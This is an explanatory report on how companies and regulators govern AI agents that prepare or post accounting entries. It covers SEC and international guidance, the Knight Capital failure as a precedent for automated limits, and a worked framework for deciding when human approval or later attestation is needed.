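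*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid advises auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. At the manufacturer, for instance, the plant might use AI to confirm that contractors did their work, and the accounting agent would treat that confirmation as independent evidence. A second part of the aid covers audit firms' own use of AI and leaves responsibility for the opinion with the auditor.

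The AICPA plans to add the guidance that auditors of agent-posted entries most need, a more detailed explanation of how to evaluate audit evidence when a company uses AI.

One argument that the existing standards suffice is that they are based on risk and evidence, not on any particular technology. BDO says that auditors do not need new categories of general IT controls, but that the existing ones (user access, program change, computer operations and program development) may have to cover models, data pipelines and agents as well as ordinary applications. BDO treats the risk of a wrong output separately from these controls. Good records of every change to an agent do not show that its accruals are right, so the auditor has to test both the controls and the output.

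The opposing argument starts from the wording of AS 2201, under which the auditor determines whether a control would work if operated by "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence". The standard defines a deficiency by what "management or employees" can prevent or detect, and attributes some of internal control's inherent limitations to human failures. It allows less testing of entirely automated controls because they are generally not subject to such failures. An agent fits neither category, because it has no professional qualifications for the auditor to assess and lacks the consistency that justifies testing a program only a few times.

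For an agent that only prepares or posts entries, the existing standards seem adequate. Posting is a step in the process, and the controls are the limits, the software checks and human review of the results. Auditors know how to test all of these, even if an agent requires more testing.

The wording is hard to apply when an agent operates the control itself, for example by approving another agent's entries. The auditor can't assess a person's competence if no person is involved, and she can't safely treat the agent as a fixed program. She could test its decisions in bulk, but AS 2201 gives no error rate at which such a control fails. COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may have to change for AI, with companies setting tolerances for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other qualities instead of a single pass or fail. Until auditors agree on such tolerances, a company that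 wants a predictable audit would do better to have a person or an ordinary program check the agent's work.

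## What regulators have said and what they already accept

No regulator appears to have set an error rate at which a control that depends on an AI agent fails. In a statement on AI in financial reporting published on 3 December 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, holds management responsible for what the agent does but seems to accept that people need not check every output as the agent produces it.

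### Hohl's statement

In the opening of *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting: The Guiding Principles Still Hold*, reproduced by Targeted News Service, Hohl writes that the technology "is reshaping the way businesses operate with unprecedented speed".

US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. *What is 'super intelligence'?* (Business Today, 2026) explains that President Trump made the change in September 2026, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) identifies the order he used as Executive Order 14434. The SEC has an SI Task Force and a Chief SI Officer, and Trump has said that it plans to make the term mandatory, according to *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term* (Bramwell, 2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Hohl's advice covers ordinary software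 that does tasks such as accruing a repair bill.

According to *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 观点新媒体, Hohl told companies that management remains responsible for accurate financial statements and effective internal control when it uses AI, and can't transfer that responsibility to a technology vendor. He expects AI to speed up analysis and help find unusual transactions, but warns that systems which are opaque, probabilistic, adaptive and able to act on their own can bring errors and fraud. He wants companies to govern these systems through their existing internal control frameworks.

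Hohl advises companies to increase human review until they have fully validated a system's reliability. Even if they gradually reduce real-time checks of each output, they must keep human oversight, and management remains accountable for the system's design, deployment, outputs and monitoring. He calls over-reliance on AI tools a failure of human accountability.

Approval before posting is a real-time check of an output. Hohl discusses companies that phase such checks out, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought every entry needed one. This is the best support the SEC has given to attestation after posting, but it is weak. Hohl treats the reduction as something companies may do and sets a limit on it, but he does not endorse it. An "output" could be a summary or a suggested match as easily as a posted accrual.

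Hohl's advice implies that the manufacturer's controller would at first approve the agent's accruals and record how many he had to correct. The company would let the agent post within limits only if that record was good. 观点新媒体 reports no sufficient error rate or trial period, so management has to choose both and defend them.

His point about vendors is stronger. If a model update made the agent leave out $6 million of repairs, the manufacturer might recover some money under its contract with the vendor, but it would still have misstated its own accounts.

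The SEC posted the statement among its speeches and statements, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is therefore advice, not a rule. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025) explains that the chief accountant is the Commission's principal adviser on accounting and auditing, but only the Commission can change its rules. Companies will probably follow his advice anyway, because the Commission consults his office on accounting questions.

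### Reminders instead of rules

Hohl's statement fits what SEC officials had been signalling for a year. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended standard disclosures in which companies would define AI, describe any board oversight of it and report its effects. SEC Chair Paul Atkins resisted. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* reports that he repeated his position in March 2026, warning that "a morass of information can do more to obscure than to illuminate". His argument was about what companies tell investors and doesn't address who approves an accounting entry, but it shows that the SEC's leadership has little interest in detailed AI rules.

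In June 2026 Michal Dusza, one of Hohl's deputies, applied the same thinking to the accounts themselves, telling a conference that the tools vary too much and change too quickly for prescriptive guidance. Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that Dusza expected the staff to issue reminders and "the right questions to be raised" within months, but did not promise this. Until then, he said, existing frameworks such as COSO's and the SEC's guidance for management would help.

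Dusza had three worries. Companies may not know which of their outside providers use AI, or what assurance those providers can offer. They may lack controls over the large volume of data that AI uses. And managers may not be keeping up with AI as it spreads through the business. In the past only a small, authorised group could change a financial system, but companies now encourage employees at every level to build things with AI. At the manufacturer, a plant employee who builds her own accruals agent could make last quarter's risk assessment out of date in an afternoon. Dusza asked whether companies update their risk assessments often enough during the year, and in enough detail.

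A year earlier, Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant, considered risk assessments and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps key to dealing with the new vulnerabilities AI creates, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). Both safeguards apply whether a person reviews an entry before or after it posts, but someone reviewing it a week later needs the record of those steps more than an approver who has the email open.

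The SEC is stricter about its own use of AI. Atkins said in March 2026 that human involvement is imperative "at every stage of our risk assessment program", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026). An algorithm may find an anomaly, but it can't be the sole basis of an enforcement action, because it does not weigh credibility or assess intent. His reason was due process for the people the agency investigates. That concern doesn't apply to a $30,000 accrual, but his distinction between finding a pattern and judging what it means resembles the one between matching two records and estimating the cost of a repair.

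When regulators rely on reminders, companies are free to design their own controls but have no safe harbour for any particular design. If the manufacturer decides that 15 random entries a day are enough, it may not learn whether the SEC agrees until something has gone wrong. A cautious general counsel could reasonably prefer human approval for that reason alone.

### Britain, Singapore and the banks

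The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) supervises auditors and writes the corporate governance code for listed companies. Its March 2026 guidance on AI in audit is for audit firms, so it does not govern how a company posts entries. UK auditing standards make the partner in charge of an audit responsible for directing, supervising and reviewing the work, whatever tools the team uses.

The governance code affects companies more directly. Under Provision 29 of the 2024 code, a board declares in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and describes any that were not. The declaration covers operational, reporting and compliance controls as well as financial ones. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so companies with calendar financial years will make their first declarations as of 31 December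 2026. A company may depart from the provision if it explains why.

The code does not rank approval above later review, and each board decides which of its controls are material. If the manufacturer were listed in London and its agent posted most accruals, the directors might well count the posting limits and the daily sample as material. They would then need evidence that both were working on 31 December, which would be hard to produce for the daily sample if the accountants had stopped sampling over Christmas.

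Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the integrity of its financial information and regulatory reporting. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager, but they have to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime does not require the manager to approve each entry. Which steps are reasonable depends on the circumstances, including how much harm an error could do.

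In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised a supplier properly. The supplier, a company in the same banking group, had provided the new computer system that TSB moved its customers to in 2018, and many of them could not get into their accounts after the move. The case did not involve AI, but a finance chief who accepted a vendor's assurance that its AI agent was accurate, without testing it, would be open to the same criticism.

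The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The guidelines would have financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Controls, including human oversight, would be in proportion to the risk. An agent that matches bank statement lines to ledger entries could therefore have quite different controls from one that estimates loan losses.

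Another Singaporean body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates technology and media, comes closer to describing an approval gate. Its voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations identify the important checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. A payment would be an obvious candidate, but a routine accrual that an accountant can reverse the next day probably would not.

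In their 2011 guidance on model risk, American bank supervisors told banks to validate models independently, monitor them and compare their results with actual outcomes. They also expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent and influential enough to get changes made. Banks were to scrutinize important models more closely, and to validate models they bought as well as those they built. The guidance did not require a person to approve each result.

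In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators replaced that guidance. The new guidance keeps the principle of proportion but excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank can still use the older methods, and probably should, but it can't cite the new guidance as approval for an agent that posts to its ledger.

| Source | Whom it addresses | Approval of each action, oversight in proportion to risk, or neither? |
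|---|---|---|
| Hohl's statement | US public companies | Oversight in proportion to risk, with more review until the company has validated the system |
| FRC guidance on AI in audit | UK audit firms | Neither, for a company's own entries |
| UK governance code | UK listed companies | Neither; the board declares whether material controls worked |
| Senior Managers Regime | UK financial firms | Neither expressly, though reasonable steps depend on the risk |
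| MAS proposal | Financial institutions in Singapore | Oversight in proportion to risk |
| IMDA framework | Organisations that use agents | Oversight in proportion to risk, with approval at important checkpoints |
| US model-risk guidance | Banks | Oversight in proportion to risk for conventional models; neither for AI agents |

None of these authorities requires a person to approve every entry. But most of them were not addressing ledgers, so the lack of a requirement is weaker evidence than express permission would be.

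### Software that trades first

The SEC has given something like that permission to stockbrokers. A large broker's computers can send thousands of orders a second, far too many for anyone to approve. Some brokers once let customers send orders to an exchange through the broker's connection with no check at all. In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which ended the practice without bringing back human approval. It works in four stages:

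1. Before an order reaches the market, software blocks it if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it appears to be a duplicate.
2. Immediately after a trade, the broker's surveillance staff receive a report of it.
3. At least once a year, the broker reviews whether its controls work, and it has to fix any problems promptly.
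4. Each year the chief executive certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The broker must also keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control. It may buy the software from someone else, but a customer whose orders the software checks can't set the limits.

The manufacturer's scheme has the same structure. Its limits of $20,000 per entry and $3 million per day correspond to the first stage, and its daily sample corresponds to the second. European rules on algorithmic trading are similar and add a "kill function" that lets a firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

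### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the biggest traders of US shares when its order-routing software failed on 1 August 2012, just over a year after brokers had to begin complying with the rule. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes the failure. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. A technician copied it to only seven of eight servers, and the eighth still held an old trading function called Power Peg. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, the eighth server sent orders to the market and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled.

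During a fault that lasted about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nobody had connected that limit to the software that could block orders. Staff watched the firm's positions on a screen that did not raise an alarm when positions passed a limit. If an automatic limit had stopped all trading once the firm's unwanted positions reached $50 million, it would have acted after about 20 seconds at that morning's average pace. Knight would then have lost about $3.5 million, if losses had stayed in proportion.

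Several of its other failures could easily happen in an accounts department:

- Nobody checked that all eight servers had the new code. A company that runs several copies of an agent could update most of them and leave one on old instructions.
- Before trading began, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. An agent's exception log can suffer the same neglect.
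- No control compared the orders leaving the router with those going in. At the manufacturer, a program could stop an agent that posts 900 accruals from 300 plant confirmations.
- Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This activated Power Peg on them too and made things worse. A company should rehearse how it will stop an agent and undo its work before it has to do so at month-end.

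The SEC also criticised the chief executive's certification because he certified only that Knight had processes for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. A manager who attests only that "a review process exists" would leave the same gap, so the manufacturer's controller states how many entries his staff checked and what they found.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule, and the SEC did not charge the chief executive. Knight's losses had already forced it to accept a rescue by investors within days and agree to merge with a rival within months. The SEC kept the rule and did not respond by requiring people to approve orders, which suggests that it blamed missing and badly connected limits rather than automation itself.

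### Where a ledger differs from a stock exchange

A wrong accounting entry is usually easier to undo than a wrong trade. Knight had to honor nearly all its trades, because the exchange cancelled only those in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. An accountant can usually reverse a wrong accrual before the company publishes its results. At its usual 1,000 entries a day, the manufacturer's everyday agent would also need two and a half days to cause a material error, even if every entry were wrong. An agent stuck in a loop could post far more, so much of this protection depends on the daily limit.

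Other differences weaken the analogy. A broker's main danger is losing money, and position limits track that risk fairly well. In a ledger, the danger is a false entry, and a false $8,000 accrual passes a $20,000 limit. Software can compare an order's price with the market price a moment earlier, but a weekend repair has no market price. Limits can cap the damage from false entries but don't reveal them, so a ledger needs much better checks after posting than a trading desk does.

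Brokers also discover problems sooner than companies discover errors in their books. Knight's losses were obvious by mid-morning, while Macy's took almost three years to discover its hidden delivery costs. And a bad trade within a broker's limits usually breaks no rule, whereas a wrong accounting entry can breach the duty to keep accurate books even if it is well within the limit that management set.

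Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker's chief executive certifies the firm's controls, not each trade. The rule is therefore a better precedent for letting the agent act within limits than for the controller's monthly signature, which covers the entries themselves. Nothing in the rule suggests that an annual signature would be frequent enough for a ledger that feeds quarterly reports.

### When regulators might accept attestation

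No authority has published a list of conditions for letting an AI agent post entries that a person reviews later. The list below combines conditions that authorities have stated with others that seem to follow from those statements. "Stated" means an authority has said it about financial reporting, though not always in a binding rule. "Inferred" means the condition comes from another field or from applying a general duty to an agent.

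| Condition | Stated or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Management, not the vendor, answers for the agent's design, deployment, outputs and monitoring | Stated | Hohl |
| The company reviews more until it has validated the agent, and keeps human oversight afterwards | Stated | Hohl |
| Someone can retrace how the agent reached an entry | Stated | Doutt |
| The company knows where its providers use AI, controls the data and updates its risk assessment during the year | Stated, as questions to ask | Dusza |
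| The checks can detect a material error in time | Stated | The SEC's definition of a material weakness |
| Reviewers finish early enough to correct the accounts before publication | Inferred | The same definition, which sets no number of days |
| Management authorises in writing the types of entry that the agent may post | Inferred | The Exchange Act allows general authorisation of transactions but does not mention authorising entries |
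| Estimates, payments and other high-stakes or irreversible actions still need approval first | Inferred | IMDA's voluntary framework for agents |
| Software blocks entries above a limit for each entry and for the total | Inferred | Rule 15c3-5 |
| The company controls those limits itself | Inferred | Rule 15c3-5 |
| Staff have tested how to stop the agent and undo its entries | Inferred | Knight Capital; European trading rules |
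| A named manager who understands the entries signs for specific checks and results | Inferred | Knight's defective certification; the UK's Senior Managers Regime |

The conditions regulators have stated mostly concern responsibility and evidence, and a company must also meet them when a person approves entries before posting. Nearly everything that makes after-the-fact attestation workable, such as the limits, the choice of entries and the signature, is inference. A company that adopts attestation should record why it chose each setting, because no regulator has prescribed it.

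The SEC seems very unlikely to object to an automatic limit on an agent's daily total, since it imposed similar limits on brokers. It is less clear how the SEC would treat the monthly signature. It might regard the signature as useful evidence of oversight, or it might give it little weight and examine the underlying sample directly. A company would be wise to design the sample so that it could defend its controls without the signature.

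The conditions apply only to ledger entries. A company that meets all of them still needs people to approve its earnings release and annual report before publication.

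## How Legal and Risk owners decide

Regulators have largely let companies choose between approval and attestation. At the manufacturer, the choice involves three people who each know things the others don't. The controller wants the agent to post more entries by itself, the general counsel worries about disclosure, and the chief accounting officer will have to explain any misstatement.

### Who holds which decision

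Many companies divide this work using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In the 2020 version, the board sets the company's risk appetite and delegates authority to management. First-line managers run the business and manage its risks. Second-line staff, in functions such as risk management and compliance, advise, monitor and challenge those managers. Internal audit, the third line, tests the arrangements independently, reports to the board and stays out of management's decisions.

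The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) replaced that text on 8 July 2026, but Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by the software vendor Protecht, the first line makes decisions, the second improves them, and the third provides assurance about how managers reach them.

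At the manufacturer, the roles might look like this:

| Who | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Owns the process and proposes how much the agent may do alone | The controller proposes that the agent post bank matches |
| Legal | Judges what the law permits and what the company must disclose | The general counsel considers whether the new control is a change the company must report |
| Risk owner | Accepts or refuses the risk that remains after the controls | The chief accounting officer accepts a possible error of up to $500,000 |
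| Risk and Compliance | Challenge the proposal and the evidence for it | A risk manager asks what happens if the nightly check fails too |
| Internal audit | Tests whether the controls work | An auditor tries to post an entry above the limit |
| Audit committee | Oversees management | A director asks why three agents depend on one model |

The risk owner usually works outside the Risk department, because under the IIA's model the first line remains responsible for managing risk. If the head of Risk accepted the risk of a wrong accrual, nobody in the second line would be well placed to challenge the decision.

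COSO recommends that every generative AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results. It also recommends a committee from legal, compliance, IT, risk management and the business to approve high-impact uses and review risk assessments. Uniqus proposes recording four owners for each agent's workflow: one each for the business process, the technology, the controls and the acceptance of risk. A small company could give one person several of these roles, but it should still record which role that person is performing.

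In practice, the first and second lines overlap. The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, points out that finance has responsibilities in both, and doubts that the revised model changes any decision a board makes. Mitchell, Elggren and Norton (2025), in *AI in Financial Reporting*, want second-line staff to double-check AI output. Those staff would then operate a control they are also supposed to challenge. The IIA allows companies to combine first-line and second-line roles, but someone else should then test the checking. The model is useful here mainly for identifying such conflicts.

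### What a risk owner cannot accept

A company's lawyers and managers cannot waive a statutory duty, though the SEC can grant exemptions. Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any agreement that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules. If the manufacturer's controls are inadequate, signing a form to accept the risk does not fix them, and the form may show investigators that management knew about the problem.

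A company also cannot pass the duty to a vendor, as Hohl's statement makes clear. In a survey by the payments software company Medius (2026), 30% of finance executives said that defined liability for the AI vendor would make finance teams trust AI more. Vendor liability could reduce what an error costs the company, but the company would still be legally responsible for it.

A risk owner may accept the chance that an error will slip through reasonable controls, but that doesn't extend to leaving an error in the accounts once she knows about it. SEC staff have warned since 1999 that a company can violate the books-and-records requirement by deliberately leaving even small misstatements uncorrected. A board can accept a material weakness while management repairs it, but the company must disclose the weakness.

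The risk owner is also limited by her delegated authority. Suppose the manufacturer's board allows the chief accounting officer to accept a possible misstatement of $500,000 for any one agent, a tenth of the $5 million that would be material. She then approves requests from ten plants for one agent each. If all ten agents use the same model, one faulty update could cause $5 million of errors, so she has accepted a material risk for the company without exceeding her authority on any single approval.

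The board therefore needs a combined limit for agents that share a model, perhaps $1 million, and the finance chief should decide how to divide it. Uniqus recommends mapping such shared dependencies and setting a short list of limits that project teams cannot relax, such as bans on unregistered agents and on changes to bank details without independent authorisation.

### Seven questions in order

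No authority prescribes a sequence for deciding how much an agent may do. COSO tells companies to consider the effect of possible errors, how fast harm could spread and how hard it would be to detect. Uniqus adds factors such as the agent's authority, reversibility, exposure to fraud and dependence on shared components. A company can turn these factors into seven questions:

1. **Does the law require a person to act first?** Legal answers this. If the answer is yes, the agent may prepare the work but not complete it, however accurate it is.
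2. **Does the action affect anything outside the ledger?** It might release a payment, send a message to a customer or give investors a figure to trade on. If the company can't block that effect, a person approves the action first.
3. **How large could a misstatement become before someone finds it?** The risk owner multiplies the most the agent could misstate in a day by the number of days an error could last. If the result exceeds her authority, finance has to lower the limits or check sooner.
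4. **Can the company reverse the error in time?** The correction has to reach every calculation that used the entry before the company publishes its results.
5. **Does the entry need judgement?** A practical test is whether two competent accountants with the same documents might record different amounts. If they might, a person should decide.
6. **What evidence shows that the agent and the checks work?** The company needs results from its own entries, and documents that the agent didn't write. Without them, the agent keeps drafting while the company collects evidence.
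7. **How would the outside auditor test the arrangement?** If she would need far more evidence than the company can produce, approval may be cheaper.

The questions about the law and outside effects come first because a company can often answer them without any data, and a good accuracy record cannot override a legal bar. The question about the size of a possible misstatement comes before the question about evidence because the amount of evidence needed depends on it. An agent that could misstate $500,000 needs much more testing than one that could misstate $5,000.

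EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* (2026) interprets COSO's guidance as requiring companies to record AI-assisted judgements in the same reporting period in which they rely on them. Under this interpretation, if the manufacturer relies on the agent in December, it can't wait until February to record the controller's reasoning. EY also advises finance chiefs to agree on standards of evidence with the auditor before the close.

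Finance should put its question to the auditor last, because she needs a definite proposal to assess, but before the agent goes live. She can give her view on testing, but independence rules bar her from making management's decisions, so the manufacturer cannot defend a bad limit by saying that she approved it.

### Bank-reconciliation matches

The manufacturer's bank accounts produce 500 lines a day. A fixed rule matches 400 of them because the date, amount and reference agree exactly. COSO advises companies to consider whether a simpler tool would do before they choose generative AI, and the fixed rule is enough for these lines. The agent handles the other 100. A typical line is a single transfer from a customer who has paid three invoices, deducted a bank fee and left out the reference.

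No law requires a person to approve a match, but a wrong one can have effects outside the ledger. If the agent credits a payment to the wrong customer, the company may send a reminder to someone who has already paid, or stop shipping to them. The controller therefore adds the condition that a person must check the agent's match before the company sends a reminder or stops shipping.

A wrong match moves money between customers' accounts without changing the total. The agent can change profit only by posting small differences, which the controller caps at $50 each. If all 100 differences posted each day were wrong and nobody noticed for 20 working days, the error would be at most $100,000, a fifth of what the chief accounting officer may accept. Accountants can usually undo a match before the books close, and two accountants with the same remittance advice would nearly always choose the same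 match.

The controller's evidence is six months of results from running the agent alongside the old process. Mitchell and colleagues recommend six to 12 months. The controller must calculate the error rate from the 100 difficult lines only, because including the 400 easy ones could reduce it to as little as one-fifth of its true value. The auditor can test the rule, the $50 cap and the accountants' samples. The agent may post these matches, and the controller attests to them each month.

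### A month-end accrual that needs judgement

The plant manager's $8,000 estimate for the weekend repair is one of about 60 each month. The law doesn't require anyone to approve them individually, and recording them doesn't release any payment. If the agent omitted all of them, expenses would be about $480,000 too low, which is just within the chief accounting officer's authority. Most of the invoices arrive before the company publishes its quarterly results, so accountants could still correct a serious error.

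On those answers alone, the company might let the agent post. But one accountant could reasonably accrue $8,000 for the repair, while another might call the contractor and accrue $12,000. The only evidence is an emailed guess, and the company can't check the estimate's accuracy until the invoice arrives.

At ten minutes each, the 60 estimates take the controller ten hours a month to approve. He has time for this if the agent handles the routine entries, so the agent drafts the estimates and he approves them before posting. If the company later required plants to agree on a price before emergency work began, many of these accruals would become simple matches, and the company could reconsider whether they need approval before posting.

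### An earnings release

Legal requires people to approve the release because disclosure controls leave the decision to publish with management. The likely effect on investors also supports this requirement. The company doesn't need to consider anything further, so an agent that had prepared 40 perfect releases would still not be allowed to publish the next one.

The remaining questions only help to design the review. Internal audit may find an error too late. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that some of the AI errors internal audit has detected reached the board or outsiders. The manufacturer's disclosure committee therefore reads the release before the finance chief approves it. New York Stock Exchange rules also require a listed company's audit committee to discuss earnings releases, but the discussion can be general, and the committee need not see each release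 in advance.

### Recording the decisions

A decision record should be short enough that people use it. With invented limits and dates, the manufacturer's three might read as follows:

| | Bank matches | Accruals that need judgement | Earnings release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Agent posts; a person attests afterwards | Agent drafts; a person approves before posting | Agent drafts and checks figures; people approve and publish |
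| **Who accepts the remaining risk** | Chief accounting officer | Chief accounting officer | Finance chief |
| **Signer** | Controller, monthly | Controller, for each entry; chief accounting officer above $100,000 | Finance chief, after the committee's review and Legal's clearance |
| **Limits** | 100 matches a day; differences up to $50; no chasing or blocking of customers without a check | No right to post; drafts only from documents attached to the entry | Approved figures only; no access to the news wire or website |
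| **Review date** | 31 March 2027 | 30 June 2027, after comparing two quarters of estimates with invoices | After each release |
| **Grounds for withdrawal** | Accountants reverse more than 1% of a week's matches, or someone changes the model or threshold without approval | Estimates differ from invoices by more than 10% in total, or the agent misses two repairs above $10,000 | The agent alters an approved figure or adds an unpublished forecast |

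For the accruals and the release, withdrawal means the agent also stops drafting. A draft that is often wrong can be worse than no draft, because it gives the approver a bad starting point.

The review date should also be an expiry date, so that the agent returns to drafting if nobody renews its permission to post. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviews at least quarterly. A company should bring the date forward if the vendor announces plans to retire the model. Uniqus advises revoking a retired agent's access as promptly as a departing employee's and keeping its records, because they still support the company's published accounts.

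### Who owns these decisions in practice

Deloitte surveyed 200 North American CFOs in the second quarter of 2026 (Equipment Finance Advisor, *North American CFOs Express Concerns About AI Governance, Risk Management*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 33% named the chief information security officer as the owner of AI governance, 19% named themselves, and 12% named the chief executive (Deloitte, *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management*, 2026). A security chief can judge who has access to an agent and how an attacker might manipulate it, but has no particular expertise in checking whether a repair cost $8,000.

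Yet Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly* (2026) reports that 96% of CFOs were somewhat or very confident in their company's AI governance framework. Some may have good reason for that confidence, but most would be certifying controls over AI that they say someone else governs.

Appointing a chief AI officer doesn't necessarily settle who decides. In a global survey, Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) found that about 48% of respondents had a chief AI officer, but only 4% said that this person made the final decision on major AI investments. Medius asked finance executives whom they would blame if an AI system caused a financial loss or a compliance problem. They split almost evenly between the technology team that installed it (28%), the finance leader who approved it (27%) and the person who acted on its recommendation (27%). These answers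 are consistent with KPMG's warning that companies are deploying agents faster than they define who owns the outcomes.

These surveys are about AI governance, investment or blame in general. No published survey appears to cover who decides whether an agent may post to the ledger. A company could let its security chief run AI policy and still leave that decision to the controller.

### Who should have the last word

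Companies can give Legal or Risk a veto, let the certifying finance chief decide, or leave the decision to a committee.

The best argument for a veto is that the people who gain from automation should not be the only judges of its safety. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI* describes a survey by the tax software company Avalara of more than 1,500 senior finance leaders with recent experience of AI agents. Half reported significant career pressure to show a return on the agents, and another 42% reported moderate pressure. Of all respondents, 29% said they focused entirely on speed. A finance leader under that pressure may persuade himself that a weekly check is enough.

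Veto power tends to make people too cautious. A general counsel will have to explain her decision if she approves an agent that later fails, but nobody will ask her about the 50 hours a day that accountants spend on routine entries if she refuses. Refusal can also lead staff to use AI secretly. In the Medius survey, 23% of finance executives believed that people in their organisation were already using unapproved AI tools. A veto also makes a risk manager a decision-maker, although Marks argues that the risk function exists to support other people's decisions.

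The argument for the finance chief is that he certifies the accounts and the controls, which is why Mitchell and colleagues give him ultimate accountability for AI in financial reporting. He can also weigh the cost of errors against the cost of checking, since both fall within his department. It would be odd to make him certify a control that someone else had imposed on him. The danger is that he would be approving his own department's savings. If his bonus depends on a cheaper and faster close, Avalara's figures suggest that he will be tempted to accept weak evidence.

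A committee has the widest knowledge. The lawyer may not know that two agents share a model, and the engineer may not know that a bank match can trigger a customer reminder. COSO's committee would bring these people together and could see the combined risk of all the agents. But each member may assume that another has checked the difficult part. Mitchell and colleagues write that "if everyone is responsible, no one has actual accountability". A committee that meets monthly is also too slow to deal with an agent that starts making errors between meetings.

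The finance chief has the best claim to decide how much risk to take, within the board's limits, because he can't delegate his certification. Legal's view should be binding on what the law requires, but not on whether a five-day delay in finding a $50 error is acceptable. The committee is better suited to setting rules for all agents and reviewing unusual cases than to approving each agent.

It should be easier to stop an agent than to give it more freedom. The controller, Legal or Risk could each suspend it for five working days without anyone else's consent, and the finance chief would then have to decide in writing whether to restart it. Finance would need the risk owner's acceptance and Legal's confirmation that no rule prohibits the change before raising the agent's limits. This arrangement favours caution because a mistaken increase in the limits could lead to a restatement, which is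 worse than the week of manual work caused by a mistaken suspension.

If the finance chief overrules an objection from Risk, he should explain why to the audit committee at its next meeting. Legal has a stronger way to escalate, because SEC rules require lawyers who work on a company's filings to report evidence of a material violation to its chief legal officer and, if they don't get an appropriate response, normally to the audit committee. The finance chief can't waive that requirement by accepting the risk.
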